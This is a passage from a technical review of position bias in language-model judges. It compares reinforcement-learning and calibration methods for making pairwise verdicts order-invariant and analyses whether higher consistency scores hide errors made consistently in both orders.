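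Xu and colleagues compared EIS-GRPO with looser methods, starting from the same judge each time. They tested the results on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench and on the 1,483 pairs of ReasoningJudgeBench, a harder set that they built themselves:

| Training | Training time | JudgeBench consistency | JudgeBench consistent accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.9% | 49.1% | 68.6% |
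| GRPO, balanced data | 1× | 73.4% | 52.0% | 75.5% |
| GRPO, both orders | 1× | 76.0% | 51.1% | 71.6% |
| GRPO, both orders | 2× | 77.7% | 51.7% | 78.0% |
| EIS-GRPO | 1× | 81.1% | 56.9% | 80.5% |

Training methods that link the two orders more tightly produce more consistent judges on JudgeBench, but the differences are small. EIS-GRPO is consistent on 12 more of the 350 pairs than the best run with duplicated data. Its advantage on the larger benchmark is similar, at 2.6 percentage points, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The methods differ more clearly in consistent accuracy, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders. Duplicating the data made the judge more consistent than balancing did but didn't improve its consistent accuracy, while EIS-GRPO improved both.

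EIS-GRPO needs enough verdicts per pair. With 16 instead of 32, its consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench was 74.9%, slightly below that of plain GRPO with balanced data and 32 verdicts. Using 64 brought no gain over 32.

Both terms of the advantage also matter. With only the term across both orders, consistency on JudgeBench was 69.4%, barely above the starting point. Xu and colleagues explain that a good verdict in the harder order receives too little credit, because the algorithm compares it with better-scoring verdicts from the easier one. In the table of advantages, a right verdict in the harder order would have an advantage of +1.00 instead of +2.73. This explains why the gain should be smaller, but it is less clear why it almost disappears.

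### J1: rewarding a judge only when it is right twice

A developer can also build the link between the two orders into the reward. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges at Meta with GRPO on 22,000 pairs of answers. They knew which answer should win because they had created the worse one automatically, for instance by having a model answer a distorted version of the question. They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch so they could compare the two verdicts. Their consistency reward is 1 if the judge is right in both orders and 0 otherwise, even if it chose the same wrong answer both times.

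They compared training with this reward to two looser versions of the same training, all on an 8-billion-parameter judge. PPE Correctness is a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs with checkable answers.

| Training | PPE flips | PPE consistent accuracy | JudgeBench flips | JudgeBench consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 30.2% | 37.4% | 32.3% |
| One random order per pair | 36.7% | 38.3% | 32.9% | 36.6% |
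| Both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 27.7% | 42.0% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 28.7% | 43.9% | 26.0% | 45.4% |

On PPE, the larger benchmark, adding the second order to the training data did not reduce flips, while the consistency reward reduced them by 8 percentage points. On JudgeBench, adding the second order accounted for most of the improvement. JudgeBench is much smaller, so the PPE result is stronger evidence, and it suggests that rewarding consistency between the two orders matters more than training on both.

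The consistency reward slightly lowered accuracy. With PPE pairs in their original order, the judge trained with the reward was right 58.4% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the version trained on both orders without it. The scores that Whitehouse and colleagues present as J1's main results match the version trained without the reward, so they are not evidence for the reward.

*ConsistRM* (2026) reports a similar difference between ordinary and consistency-aware training. A standard fine-tuning method improved order consistency by 1.4 points, while self-training that took consistency into account improved it by 5.3. *ConsistRM* suggests that on difficult pairs, ordinary training teaches a shallow association between prompts and answers.

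### PA-GRPO: rewarding agreement itself

The methods above give no reward when a judge reaches the same wrong verdict in both orders. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add a separate reward for agreement across orders, whether or not the verdicts are right. Their method, PA-GRPO, also covers multiple-choice questions, where the options can appear in many orders. For a pairwise judge, it works as follows.

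The judge writes eight verdicts for each order of the two answers. The algorithm replaces each label with the text it refers to, so that A in one order and B in the other count as the same choice. Each verdict gets a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The algorithm then pairs the first verdict in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. Both verdicts in a pair get another +1 if they choose the same text and −1 if they don't. Smaller rewards encourage a suitable length and format.

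In PA-GRPO, all 16 verdicts share a baseline, which is their average total reward. A verdict's advantage is its total reward minus this baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the 16 total rewards. If the rewards hardly vary, PA-GRPO sets every advantage to zero. Unlike EIS-GRPO, it has no additional term within each order.

The rewards of the three methods show what each one encourages. Leaving out format and length, two matched verdicts earn:

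| Verdicts in the two orders | EIS-GRPO | J1's consistency reward | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Right, wrong | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 and −2 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

A judge flips when it picks a different answer after the order is swapped, and makes a consistent error when it picks the wrong answer both times. EIS-GRPO rewards a flip more than a consistent error, because one of the two verdicts in a flip is right. J1 gives both outcomes the same reward. PA-GRPO gives the consistent error a higher reward, averaging 0 per verdict against −1 for the flip. A judge that cannot tell which answer is better can therefore raise its reward by picking the same answer in both orders. Any rule that picks the same text both times works, such as choosing the longer answer.

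The weight *λ* of the agreement reward determines how strongly PA-GRPO favours consistent errors over flips. A consistent error earns −1 + *λ* per verdict, and a flip earns −*λ* on average. The two are equal at *λ* = 0.5, and above that the consistent error earns more. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested three weights with Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench and chose *λ* = 1. Raising *λ* from 0.5 to 1 and then 2 increased consistency from 86.4% to 88.0% and then 88.6%, but reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 77.6% and then 76.5%. Being right in both orders earns the most at every weight, so the reward gives a judge that can recognise the better answer no incentive to choose the worse one.

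The main result on MT-Bench is a large improvement over the untrained Llama-3.1-8B:

| Judge | Consistency | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.2% | 59.6% | 22.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 80.6% | 75.7% | 65.4% |
| GRPO with agreement reward only | 83.1% | 75.2% | 66.5% |
| GRPO with shared baseline only | 84.2% | 76.6% | 67.8% |
| PA-GRPO | 88.0% | 77.6% | 71.7% |

Plain GRPO, which trained on both orders as independent prompts, accounts for 55 of the 63 percentage points gained. Part of the difference between the first and last rows comes from reasoning. The untrained judge answered directly, while the PA-GRPO judge reasoned before its verdict and reached 88.0%. When the untrained judge also reasoned first, its consistency was 68.2%. The PA-GRPO judge still reached 85.5% when it answered directly, so the improvement does not depend on written reasoning.

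The choice of training pairs probably helped all the trained versions. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues took pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and kept only those where Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict when the answers were swapped.

The agreement reward alone raised consistency by 2.5 points and lowered accuracy by 0.5, which shows that consistency can rise without any gain in accuracy. This does not establish that rewarding agreement makes a judge less accurate, because the loss is small and accuracy rose on some of the other judge benchmarks and fell on others. The shared baseline alone improved both consistency and accuracy. Together, the two changes raised consistency by 7.4 points, more than the sum of their separate effects.

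The way advantages are calculated suggests why the agreement reward and the shared baseline work better together. If a judge always picks the first answer, every verdict earns 0 in one order and −2 in the other. With a separate baseline for each order, all verdicts in the same order get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the agreement reward changes nothing. With a shared baseline, the verdicts that earned 0 get an advantage of +1 and those that earned −2 get −1.

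When a judge chooses the same wrong answer in all its verdicts on a pair, every verdict gets the same reward. The judge then learns nothing from that pair under any version of GRPO described here, even one with a shared baseline. A consistent error can therefore be harder to correct than a flip, since only training on other pairs might change it.

The benefit of linking the orders also varies with the model and the benchmark. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, was already 83.4% consistent on MT-Bench before training. Plain GRPO raised this to 90.6% and PA-GRPO to 91.6%. On JudgeBench, PA-GRPO made the same model 1 point more consistent but 2 points less accurate than plain GRPO did. With Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, a supervised method called PIF reached 84.6% consistency, close to PA-GRPO. PIF trains a model to match labels with options by showing it incorrect combinations. These swaps all move an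 answer's label together with its position, and the trained judges respond differently when only one changes.

### Correcting the verdict after the judge gives it

Training requires access to the model's parameters, but many developers use judges through a paid service and can change only what they do with the output. They can average the verdicts from both orders, which removes the effect of position but doubles the number of calls. With calibration methods, they try to estimate the bias on a small set of pairs and then correct new verdicts made in a single order.

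Zheng, Yuan and colleagues describe a method called PriDe and tested it against their own. PriDe assumes that a model's probability for each label combines a prior preference for that label with its assessment of the answer. For a pair *x* and *y*, PriDe estimates the prior by averaging each label's log-probability over the two orders. The log-odds of this prior are the position part, *p*. PriDe then averages the priors from a small set of pairs and divides each new probability by that average. In log-odds, this subtracts a typical position part, *p̄*, and leaves *p* − *p̄* + *d*.

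The correction is exact only if the position part is the same on every pair. If a judge favours the first place by 0.6 on half the pairs and the second place by 0.6 on the other half, *p̄* is about zero and PriDe corrects almost nothing. PriDe can remove a general preference for one position, but it can't prevent flips when the position a judge favours varies from pair to pair. It only estimates a bias and subtracts it, so it rewards neither agreement nor correctness.

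CalibraEval instead learns a function that corrects the judge's probabilities so that its verdicts stay the same when the answers or their labels are swapped. It uses no data on which answer is better, so it optimizes only for agreement, as contrast-consistent search does. The function also preserves the ranking of the probabilities, which limits how far it can change the judge's original judgments.

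Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested CalibraEval and PriDe on Llama-3.1-8B. On MT-Bench, CalibraEval raised consistency from 25.2% to 42.1% and PriDe raised it to 46.2%, but the untrained judge reached 68.2% by reasoning first. On JudgeBench, both methods reduced consistency from 34.8% to about 16%, although they slightly increased the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders. These results come from a competitor's tests on one small model, and they don't show how well either method would work with its original developers' settings. With Qwen3-32B on MT-Bench, PriDe raised consistency from 83.4% to 86.1%, while CalibraEval lowered it to 79.1%.

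The correction has to match the size of each judge's bias. *BayesJudge* estimated position effects of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5 on the same summaries, where a negative number means the judge favours the summary shown second. A correction large enough for Claude-Haiku-4.5 would give DeepSeek-V4-Flash a strong bias towards the summary shown first.

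*DIAL* (2026) therefore estimates a separate position effect for each judge in a panel and calibrates the panel's verdicts with a small set of human preferences. In one test, it received only 5% of the swapped copies. In another, the panel included artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of content. DIAL's results stayed stable as the imbalance between the two orders grew and when the artificial judges were added, while methods that did not account for order got worse. The human preferences also give DIAL information about quality that CalibraEval and PriDe do not use.

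Zheng, Yuan and colleagues object that calibration adjusts the model's probabilities without correcting its underlying reasoning. Corrected probabilities may be enough for a leaderboard. The objection also applies to training unless there is evidence that training changes more than the final verdict, and a higher consistency score alone does not show this.

### Judges that cannot see the order

A model's design can also prevent order from affecting the verdict, without rewarding agreement between the two orders. A standard language model processes each word using only the words before it, so the first answer affects how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. The model also receives information about each word's position in the text. PINE and RoToR, two methods that Zheng, Yuan and colleagues mention, change which words can affect the processing of which others, or change the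 position information. If the changes treat the two answers identically and the labels have no effect of their own, *p* is zero on every pair.

Pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one answer at a time, is a simpler way to hide the order. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise version of J1 on the same labelled pairs. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 and earns a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. The reward only needs to encourage correct judgments, not agreement between the two orders, because the judge never sees the answers in an order.

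At 8 billion parameters, the pointwise judge ranked 53.8% of PPE pairs correctly, while the best pairwise judge had a consistent accuracy of 43.9%. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judges do better on this stricter measure. But part of the gap arises because the pairwise judge flipped on 28.7% of pairs, and each flip counts as a failure even though one of the two verdicts was right. The pointwise judge gave equal scores on 9.4% of pairs. If each tie counts as half a correct answer, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average of 58.3% over the two orders. On this benchmark, hiding the order made the judge much more stable but not noticeably better at recognising the right answer.

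In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use pointwise scores to train a judge that can work in both pointwise and pairwise formats. After ordinary supervised training, they show the model two judgments of the same pair of answers, one that ignores a change such as a swap and one that displays a bias, and train it to prefer the unbiased judgment. In a final stage of GRPO, they reward the judge when its pointwise scores and pairwise verdict agree. This indirectly encourages the same verdict in both orders, since a pairwise judge that always matched its pointwise scores would be swap-invariant.

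The two formats still often disagree after training. On a test set built the same way as the training data, they agreed on 65.5% of cases, compared with 60.6% for the model Yang and colleagues started from.

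## Is the preference for a position removed or only suppressed?

A verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped if the content part, *d*, is larger in magnitude than the position part, *p*. Training can make a judge more consistent in several ways. It can shrink the original position preference to zero, add a second preference that cancels it in the training format, or leave *p* alone and enlarge *d* so that position decides fewer pairs. All three raise the consistency score, but only the first removes the preference.

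If training had removed the preference, the judge would also ignore changes of order that were not in its training, such as relabelled answers, longer lists or a rearranged scoring guide. It would still ignore order under a new prompt and after further training on other data. No component inside the model would push the verdict towards a particular position. This last condition is the strictest because it rules out even opposite pushes that cancel exactly, which do no harm. It matters because pushes that cancel on familiar prompts may not cancel on new ones.

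### Separating the label from the place

An ordinary swap changes both an answer's place and its label, so the text that came first as A now comes second as B. A judge might favour the first place, the letter A, or both. PA-GRPO, which rewards a judge for choosing the same text in both orders, trains only on this joint change. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues therefore also tested their trained version of Llama-3.1-8B by changing only the labels or only the order.

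The table shows the possible layouts for the question about ice, which has one answer about density and one about cold. Suppose coming first adds *f* to an answer's log-odds of winning, the label A adds *a*, and the content part favours the density answer by *d*.

| Layout | Shown first | Shown second | Log-odds of the density answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A: density | B: cold | *d* + *f* + *a* |
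| Labels and order changed | A: cold | B: density | *d* − *f* − *a* |
| Only labels changed | B: density | A: cold | *d* + *f* − *a* |
| Only order changed | B: cold | A: density | *d* − *f* + *a* |

The ordinary swap compares the top two rows, where the position part is *p* = *f* + *a*. Training can bring *p* to zero by making both preferences zero or by making them equal and opposite. Suppose *f* = 1 and *a* = −1, so the judge favours the first place and the letter B equally. If the density answer is better by 0.3, its log-odds are 0.3 in both layouts, and the judge passes the swap test. But if the density answer moves from first to second place and keeps the letter A, its log-odds fall to −1.7 and the judge picks the cold answer.

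The trained judge's consistency was measured under each change. PreferenceBench is a set of answer pairs with criteria written for each question.

| Benchmark | Untrained, both changed | Trained, both changed | Trained, only labels | Trained, only order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2% | 88.0% | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| RewardBench | 31.5% | 82.7% | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6% | 87.2% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
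| JudgeBench | 34.8% | 58.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% |

On MT-Bench and RewardBench, the judge is almost as consistent when only the order of the answers changes as when the order and labels both change, so its consistency there does not depend on the two changing together. On PreferenceBench, its consistency falls by more than 20 points when either changes alone. On JudgeBench, it stays fairly consistent when only the labels change, but changing only the order flips more than half of its verdicts.

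These losses may mean that training taught the judge to offset one preference with another. If *f* and *a* were constant and both favoured the usual first answer, changing only the labels or only the order could flip only pairs that changing both also flips. But on PreferenceBench, changing both flips 12.8% of pairs, while changing only the labels flips 37.2% and changing only the order flips 33.1%. On JudgeBench, changing only the order flips 54.5% and changing both flips 41.7%. A label preference that partly cancels a position preference would produce these extra flips. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also link the PreferenceBench result to their training, which never separates label from position.

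Alternatively, the judge may have lost its preferences but make mistakes when the layout is unfamiliar. Both isolated changes put label B before label A, which the training prompts never did, so the judge might recognise the better text but write the wrong letter. Its accuracy on PreferenceBench fell from 86.2% to about 75% in both isolated tests. Each test averages the usual layout with one where B comes first, so if accuracy in the usual layout stayed at 86%, it was about 63% when B came first.

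The direction of the errors could distinguish these explanations. Preferences that cancel in the usual layout would add up when B comes first and push most errors towards the same position, whereas confusion over letters would spread them over both. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues do not report the direction, and neither explanation accounts for the large difference between PreferenceBench and MT-Bench.

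The losses are also hard to interpret without the untrained model's scores on the same tests. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives these scores, because the untrained model was tested only on the joint change. It may well have scored higher on the separate changes than the 22.6% it scored on the joint one. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that an older model, Llama-2 7B, had one internal preference for the letter A and another for the first option. Both favour the same answer in the usual layout, where the first option is labelled A.

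Suppose the untrained Llama-3.1-8B had two such preferences of equal strength. Changing only the labels or only the order would make them cancel out, and the judge would follow *d*. If the answer that *d* favours came first half the time, each isolated change would flip half as many pairs as the joint change. On PreferenceBench the joint change flips 77.4% of pairs, so each isolated change would leave a consistency of about 61%. The trained judge's 62.8% and 66.9% would then be hardly any improvement. The same calculation gives about 63% for MT-Bench, where the trained judge does far better.

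Other assumptions give very different baselines. If the untrained model's verdict depended only on place, new labels would never change it, and the trained judge's 62.8% would be clearly worse. Running the untrained model on both isolated tests would measure the baselines directly. For a developer who always labels the first answer A, only the joint change of place and label matters, and training greatly improved the judge's consistency under it.

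### New prompts and further training

In an appendix, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested whether the improvement depends on the wording of the prompt. They rewrote the prompt extensively but kept the letters A and B, then measured how unevenly the judge treats the two letters. One measure, RStd, compares the judge's accuracy when the correct reply is A with its accuracy when the correct reply is B, and is zero when the two are equal. The other, CKLD, compares how often the judge gives each reply with how often that reply is correct.

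On MT-Bench, RStd was 0.364 for the untrained model, 0.019 after training, and 0.025 after training with the new prompt. RStd also changed little on the other six benchmarks, so the judge's average preference for one letter stayed low.

Like preference fairness, RStd and CKLD do not detect flips that cancel out. On JudgeBench, the method from *UniBias*, which switches off biased components, had a lower RStd (0.050 against 0.092) and a lower CKLD than PA-GRPO, but the resulting judge was consistent on only 23.0% of pairs, against 58.3% for PA-GRPO. Consistency figures for the new prompt would have been a more direct test, but Zheng, Yuan and colleagues give none.

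Unlike the original, the new prompt also tells the judge to disregard the order and the labels. The effect of this instruction is hard to predict. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests at the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in which eight models together chose the second answer about 61% of the time. With the labels (A) and (B), telling the models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second answer by more than 5 percentage points. With other labels, the same instruction had different effects. Small changes in wording or label style could also move the preference by 5 to 10 points. These were general-purpose models, but the results suggest that a swap-trained judge should also be tested with new labels and with prompts that do not mention order.

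Further training could also undo a judge's consistency, for example if a developer adapts it to medical questions with data that show every pair of answers in only one order. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues did not train their judge again on other data, so their results cannot show whether its consistency would last.

### Longer lists, rubrics and criteria

The four answers to a multiple-choice question can appear in 24 orders. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on only five of these orders (the four rotations of the list and one reversal) and tested it on all 24. They measured consistency as the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer. Consistency rose from 68.9% to 81.9% on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, and from 40.0% to 57.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

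Training on all 24 answer orders instead of five raised the share of TinyMMLU questions on which the most frequent answer was correct only from 75% to 77%. The model trained on five orders therefore seems to have learned something more general than those orders. But this training used four-option questions, so it does not show how a judge trained on pairs would handle a list of four.

Order can also matter when the judge sees a single answer. Many pointwise prompts include a rubric that lists what each score means, and the judge has to choose an entry from the list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) showed six open models a five-point rubric in ten different orders, with every score appearing twice in each place. A judge unaffected by order would choose each place 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the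 time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the last place 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

When a prompt asked for separate scores on qualities such as coherence and fluency, the score for a quality also depended on its place in the list. This effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and the largest difference between places was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A judge could therefore ignore the order of the rubric's scores and still be affected by the order of its criteria.

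These effects can change which answer wins. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, once with the rubric in its usual order and once with scores averaged over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15 to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since averaging can separate answers that received the same whole-number score. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options left the bias almost unchanged, but adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced it by about a third.

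These results show that a preference for a position can arise even when there are no answers to swap. The six models are general-purpose, so the results are not evidence that swap training fails to carry over to rubrics. Training on swapped pairs gives a judge no direct practice with rubrics or criteria, and no published study appears to have measured these effects in the same judge before and after such training.

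### Learned invariance in image recognition

In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in four orientations. One network learned from rotated copies, much as a judge learns from swapped pairs. It reached 94.0% accuracy, almost the same as the 94.6% of a network whose design forces it to ignore rotation.

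Moskalev and colleagues then mapped which pixels each network relied on and checked whether the map turned with the image. A score of 1 means the map turned exactly with the image. The network with built-in symmetry scored 1.00, while the one trained on rotated copies scored 0.17 because it had learned separate features for each orientation. When they gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, the outputs of the network trained on rotated copies soon began to depend on orientation.

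In a third network, they added a penalty for any change in the raw output after a rotation, which is a closer parallel to PA-GRPO's reward for agreement. The network scored 0.95 and remained invariant on the blended images, but its accuracy fell to 87.9%. Moskalev and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty, which they say made the network less sensitive to all changes in the image, not only to rotation.

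Other results are mixed. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that networks trained on rotated copies of images lost their invariance to rotation on a new kind of image. But *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) finds that small networks that learned invariance from altered copies of digits kept most of it on a completely different dataset.

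The evidence for judges is more encouraging, at least when the content is new but the test is still the ordinary swap of two answers. After PA-GRPO training on pairs from Chatbot Arena, consistency under this swap rose on all four of the other judge benchmarks. It remained lowest on JudgeBench, possibly because the questions there are hard and verdicts change more easily when the decision is close.

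The image networks are an imperfect comparison because they were tiny and learned only from the images, whereas a judge starts as a large language model already trained on a great deal of text. Rotating a digit also leaves its label unchanged, but a judge must switch its reply between A and B when the answers are swapped. It therefore has to process the two orders somewhat differently, so a difference inside the model does not show that it favours a position.

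### A bias hidden from its own measure

A bias can disappear from a measurement without disappearing from the model, as an older debate about word embeddings shows. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with related words close together. Two methods tried to remove gender bias by reducing how far words such as "nurse" lay along the direction between "he" and "she". Their developers then measured their success along that same direction.

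In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) sorted the altered embeddings of the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two groups by similarity. The groups still matched the words' original gender bias with 92.5% accuracy after one method and 85.6% after the other. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words, and it recovered the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively. For example, "nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it could still be close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

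Consistency could likewise become a poor measure of a judge's preferences once training targets it directly. But a leaderboard needs verdicts that do not depend on order, whereas the "he" to "she" direction was only an indicator of gender bias. Gonen and Goldberg also showed only that a classifier could recover the bias from the embeddings, not that another system would act on it.

Recovering information about position from a judge proves even less. The judge has to encode which answer is labeled A before it can name that answer, so a classifier could read each answer's position from the judge's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt, even if the judge were perfectly fair.

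### Intervening inside the judge

To find out whether a component still pushes the verdict towards one position, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the verdict moves. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this with 41 judges in *Opening LLM Judges* (2026). They ranked each model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, by their contribution to position bias. Switching off the top heads reduced the bias by 33 to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. Researchers can therefore locate causes of position bias, although much of it remained after these interventions.

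Zhou and colleagues switched off biased components in Llama-2 7B, which raised its average accuracy on 12 language tasks from 67.1% to 70.5%. None of the tasks involved comparing two chatbot answers. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues later applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B as a judge. Its consistency rose from 25.2% to 59.4% on MT-Bench but fell on JudgeBench.

The way researchers choose components may explain some of this unevenness. Zhou and colleagues looked for components whose own output directly favoured one label. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that 82% of the biased effect was indirect, passing through other components before reaching the verdict. When they ranked components by direct contribution, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with a ranking by the effect of removing each one. A search for direct contributions could therefore miss a judge's strong internal preference for one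 position.

Steering, another kind of intervention, adds a chosen pattern to the activations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to study seven surface biases in judges that score one answer at a time. Adding a pattern made a judge score an ordinary answer as if it came with a misleading cue, such as a note about what most reviewers thought of it. When an answer did contain the cue, subtracting the pattern restored the original score. Position was not among the seven biases, and the paper does not claim that judges normally use these patterns when scoring. Steering a swap-trained judge towards the first answer would likewise not show that order still affects it in normal use.

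No published study appears to have examined a judge in this way before and after swap training. Mukherjee and Sitaram's wider panel of 50 judges includes JudgeLM, which was trained on swapped copies, but they pool the judges' results on position bias, so JudgeLM's cannot be separated out.

PA-GRPO would suit such a study because Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the model's original weights and adds a small trained correction. The correction might stop the original components from responding to position, or it might add an opposite bias that cancels theirs. To find out which, a researcher could show the judge pairs of identical answers, where any preference must come from position or label, and switch off the components one at a time. If two opposite biases were cancelling, switching off the source of one should make a preference reappear.

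## What happens to the verdicts that used to flip?

When training stops a judge from flipping on a pair, the judge may settle on the worse answer. Consistency alone does not show how often this happens, but if the judge has to name a winner, we can calculate it from consistency and consistent accuracy together.

### Counting the errors that a swap exposes

Let *c* be the judge's consistent accuracy (right twice), *e* its consistent error (wrong twice) and *f* the share of pairs on which it flips. The three add up to 1, and consistency is *c* + *e*, so

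*e* = consistency − *c*

Each flip contains one right verdict and one wrong one. If the judge sees each pair only once, in a random order, its expected accuracy is therefore

accuracy = *c* + *f*/2

and its error rate is *e* + *f*/2. An order swap exposes the errors in *f*/2, because the two verdicts contradict each other, but it misses those in *e*.

Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 40 of 100 pairs when the two answers are swapped, and training makes it pick one answer at random for each of those pairs and stick to it. It will now be right in both orders on about 20 more pairs and wrong in both orders on about 20 more. Its consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders, rises by about 20 percentage points, while its average accuracy across the two orders stays about the same. A judge can therefore raise its consistent accuracy without getting better at telling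 good answers from bad.

The table applies the formulas to two trained judges. Xu and colleagues trained one with EIS-GRPO, which rewards correct verdicts in both orders. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained the other, a Llama-3.1-8B judge, with PA-GRPO, which also rewards agreement. The published figures are consistency, consistent accuracy and, for MT-Bench, accuracy. All the other figures are calculated from these.

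| Judge and benchmark | Flips | Right twice | Wrong twice | Accuracy | Share of errors a swap exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, before EIS-GRPO | 31.1% | 49.1% | 19.7% | 64.7% | 44% |
| JudgeBench, after EIS-GRPO | 18.9% | 56.9% | 24.3% | 66.3% | 28% |
| MT-Bench, before PA-GRPO | 74.8% | 22.2% | 3.0% | 59.6% | 93% |
| MT-Bench, after PA-GRPO | 12.0% | 71.7% | 16.3% | 77.6% | 27% |

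EIS-GRPO raised consistent accuracy on JudgeBench by almost 8 points but accuracy by only 1.6. Of the 350 pairs, 109 flipped before training and 66 afterwards. The judge got 27 more pairs right in both orders and 16 more wrong in both. These are net changes, since some pairs that never flipped may also have changed. On the larger ReasoningJudgeBench, flips fell by 177, with 109 more pairs right in both orders and 68 more wrong in both. Accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.8%. Xu and colleagues give slightly different consistency figures for the same two judges in an appendix, and those would put the accuracy gain at only 0.4 points.

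Ordinary GRPO on duplicated data did worse. In the longer of the two runs, 31 fewer JudgeBench pairs flipped, but only 9 more were judged correctly in both orders, while 22 more were judged incorrectly in both. Accuracy fell from 64.7% to 62.9%, even though consistency and consistent accuracy both improved.

PA-GRPO cut its judge's error rate on MT-Bench from about 40% to 22%. For every extra pair that the judge got wrong in both answer orders, it got almost four more right in both. But the remaining errors are harder to find. Before training, swapping the answers would have exposed nearly all of the judge's wrong verdicts, because they came from pairs where the swap changed its verdict. After training, a swap exposes only about a quarter of them.

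When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues doubled the weight of the agreement reward, flips fell by another 0.6 percentage points, but consistent error rose by 1.8 points, from 16.3% to 18.1%.

### A direct check, and where the formula fails

Whitehouse and colleagues measured accuracy in each order separately, so we can check the accounting against their results for J1. On PPE Correctness, adding the consistency reward to training on both orders raised consistent accuracy by 4.8 points, but accuracy averaged over the two orders slipped from 58.8% to 58.3%. The share of pairs wrong in both orders, which equals 1 minus the sum of the two accuracies, plus consistent accuracy, rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The judge's verdicts flipped less often, but they were no more accurate. The reward did better on JudgeBench, where average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 58.5% and errors in both orders rose by only 1 point.

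J1's reward gives nothing for a consistent error, but it still encourages a judge to choose the same answer in both orders, even when the judge can't tell which is better. If the judge always picks the answer shown first, it is right in only one of the two orders and never earns the reward. If it instead picks an answer at random and sticks with it in both orders, it earns the reward half the time.

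The formula for accuracy assumes that every output names one of the two answers. It matches PA-GRPO's published accuracy on MT-Bench to within about 0.1 points, before and after training, but it is unreliable on JudgeBench. There, the formula gives 38.7% for the untrained judge, based on its consistency and consistent accuracy, while the published accuracy is 35.0%. Outputs that name neither answer could explain this gap, because they can make a pair inconsistent without adding a correct verdict. They may not be the whole explanation, though, because the trained judge's published accuracy is higher than the formula's result, at 57.1% compared with 53.3%.

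### Flips as a sign of doubt

A verdict flips only when the judge's preference for a position outweighs its preference for one text's content, so a flip shows that the content preference was comparatively weak. This is why flips are more common when the answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found that the length of the prompt's components only weakly influenced position bias in their tests.

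Difficulty has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues compared 11 judges on JudgeBench and on three easier benchmarks covering helpfulness and safety, long answers to open questions, and summaries. The judges were less consistent on harder tasks, and least consistent on JudgeBench. Only one answer in each JudgeBench pair is correct, so the gap in quality is large, but a judge that cannot solve the problem does not detect the gap. A flip is thus a sign of the judge's own uncertainty, which depends on its ability as well as on the pair. This fits Norman and colleagues' finding that small and inexpensive models had the strongest position biases, and reasoning and frontier models the weakest.

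When a judge is in doubt, position often decides its verdict. Xu and colleagues conclude that judges on hard tasks are close to guessing at random, but although the doubt may be real, the verdicts are often predictable. On the SummEval summaries in *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second, in both orders, on 273 pairs and whichever came first on only 27. Random guessing would have made the two counts similar. Yagubyan found that position had a significant effect on 24 of 29 questions even for GPT-4.1-mini, whose overall preference for the first answer was not significant.

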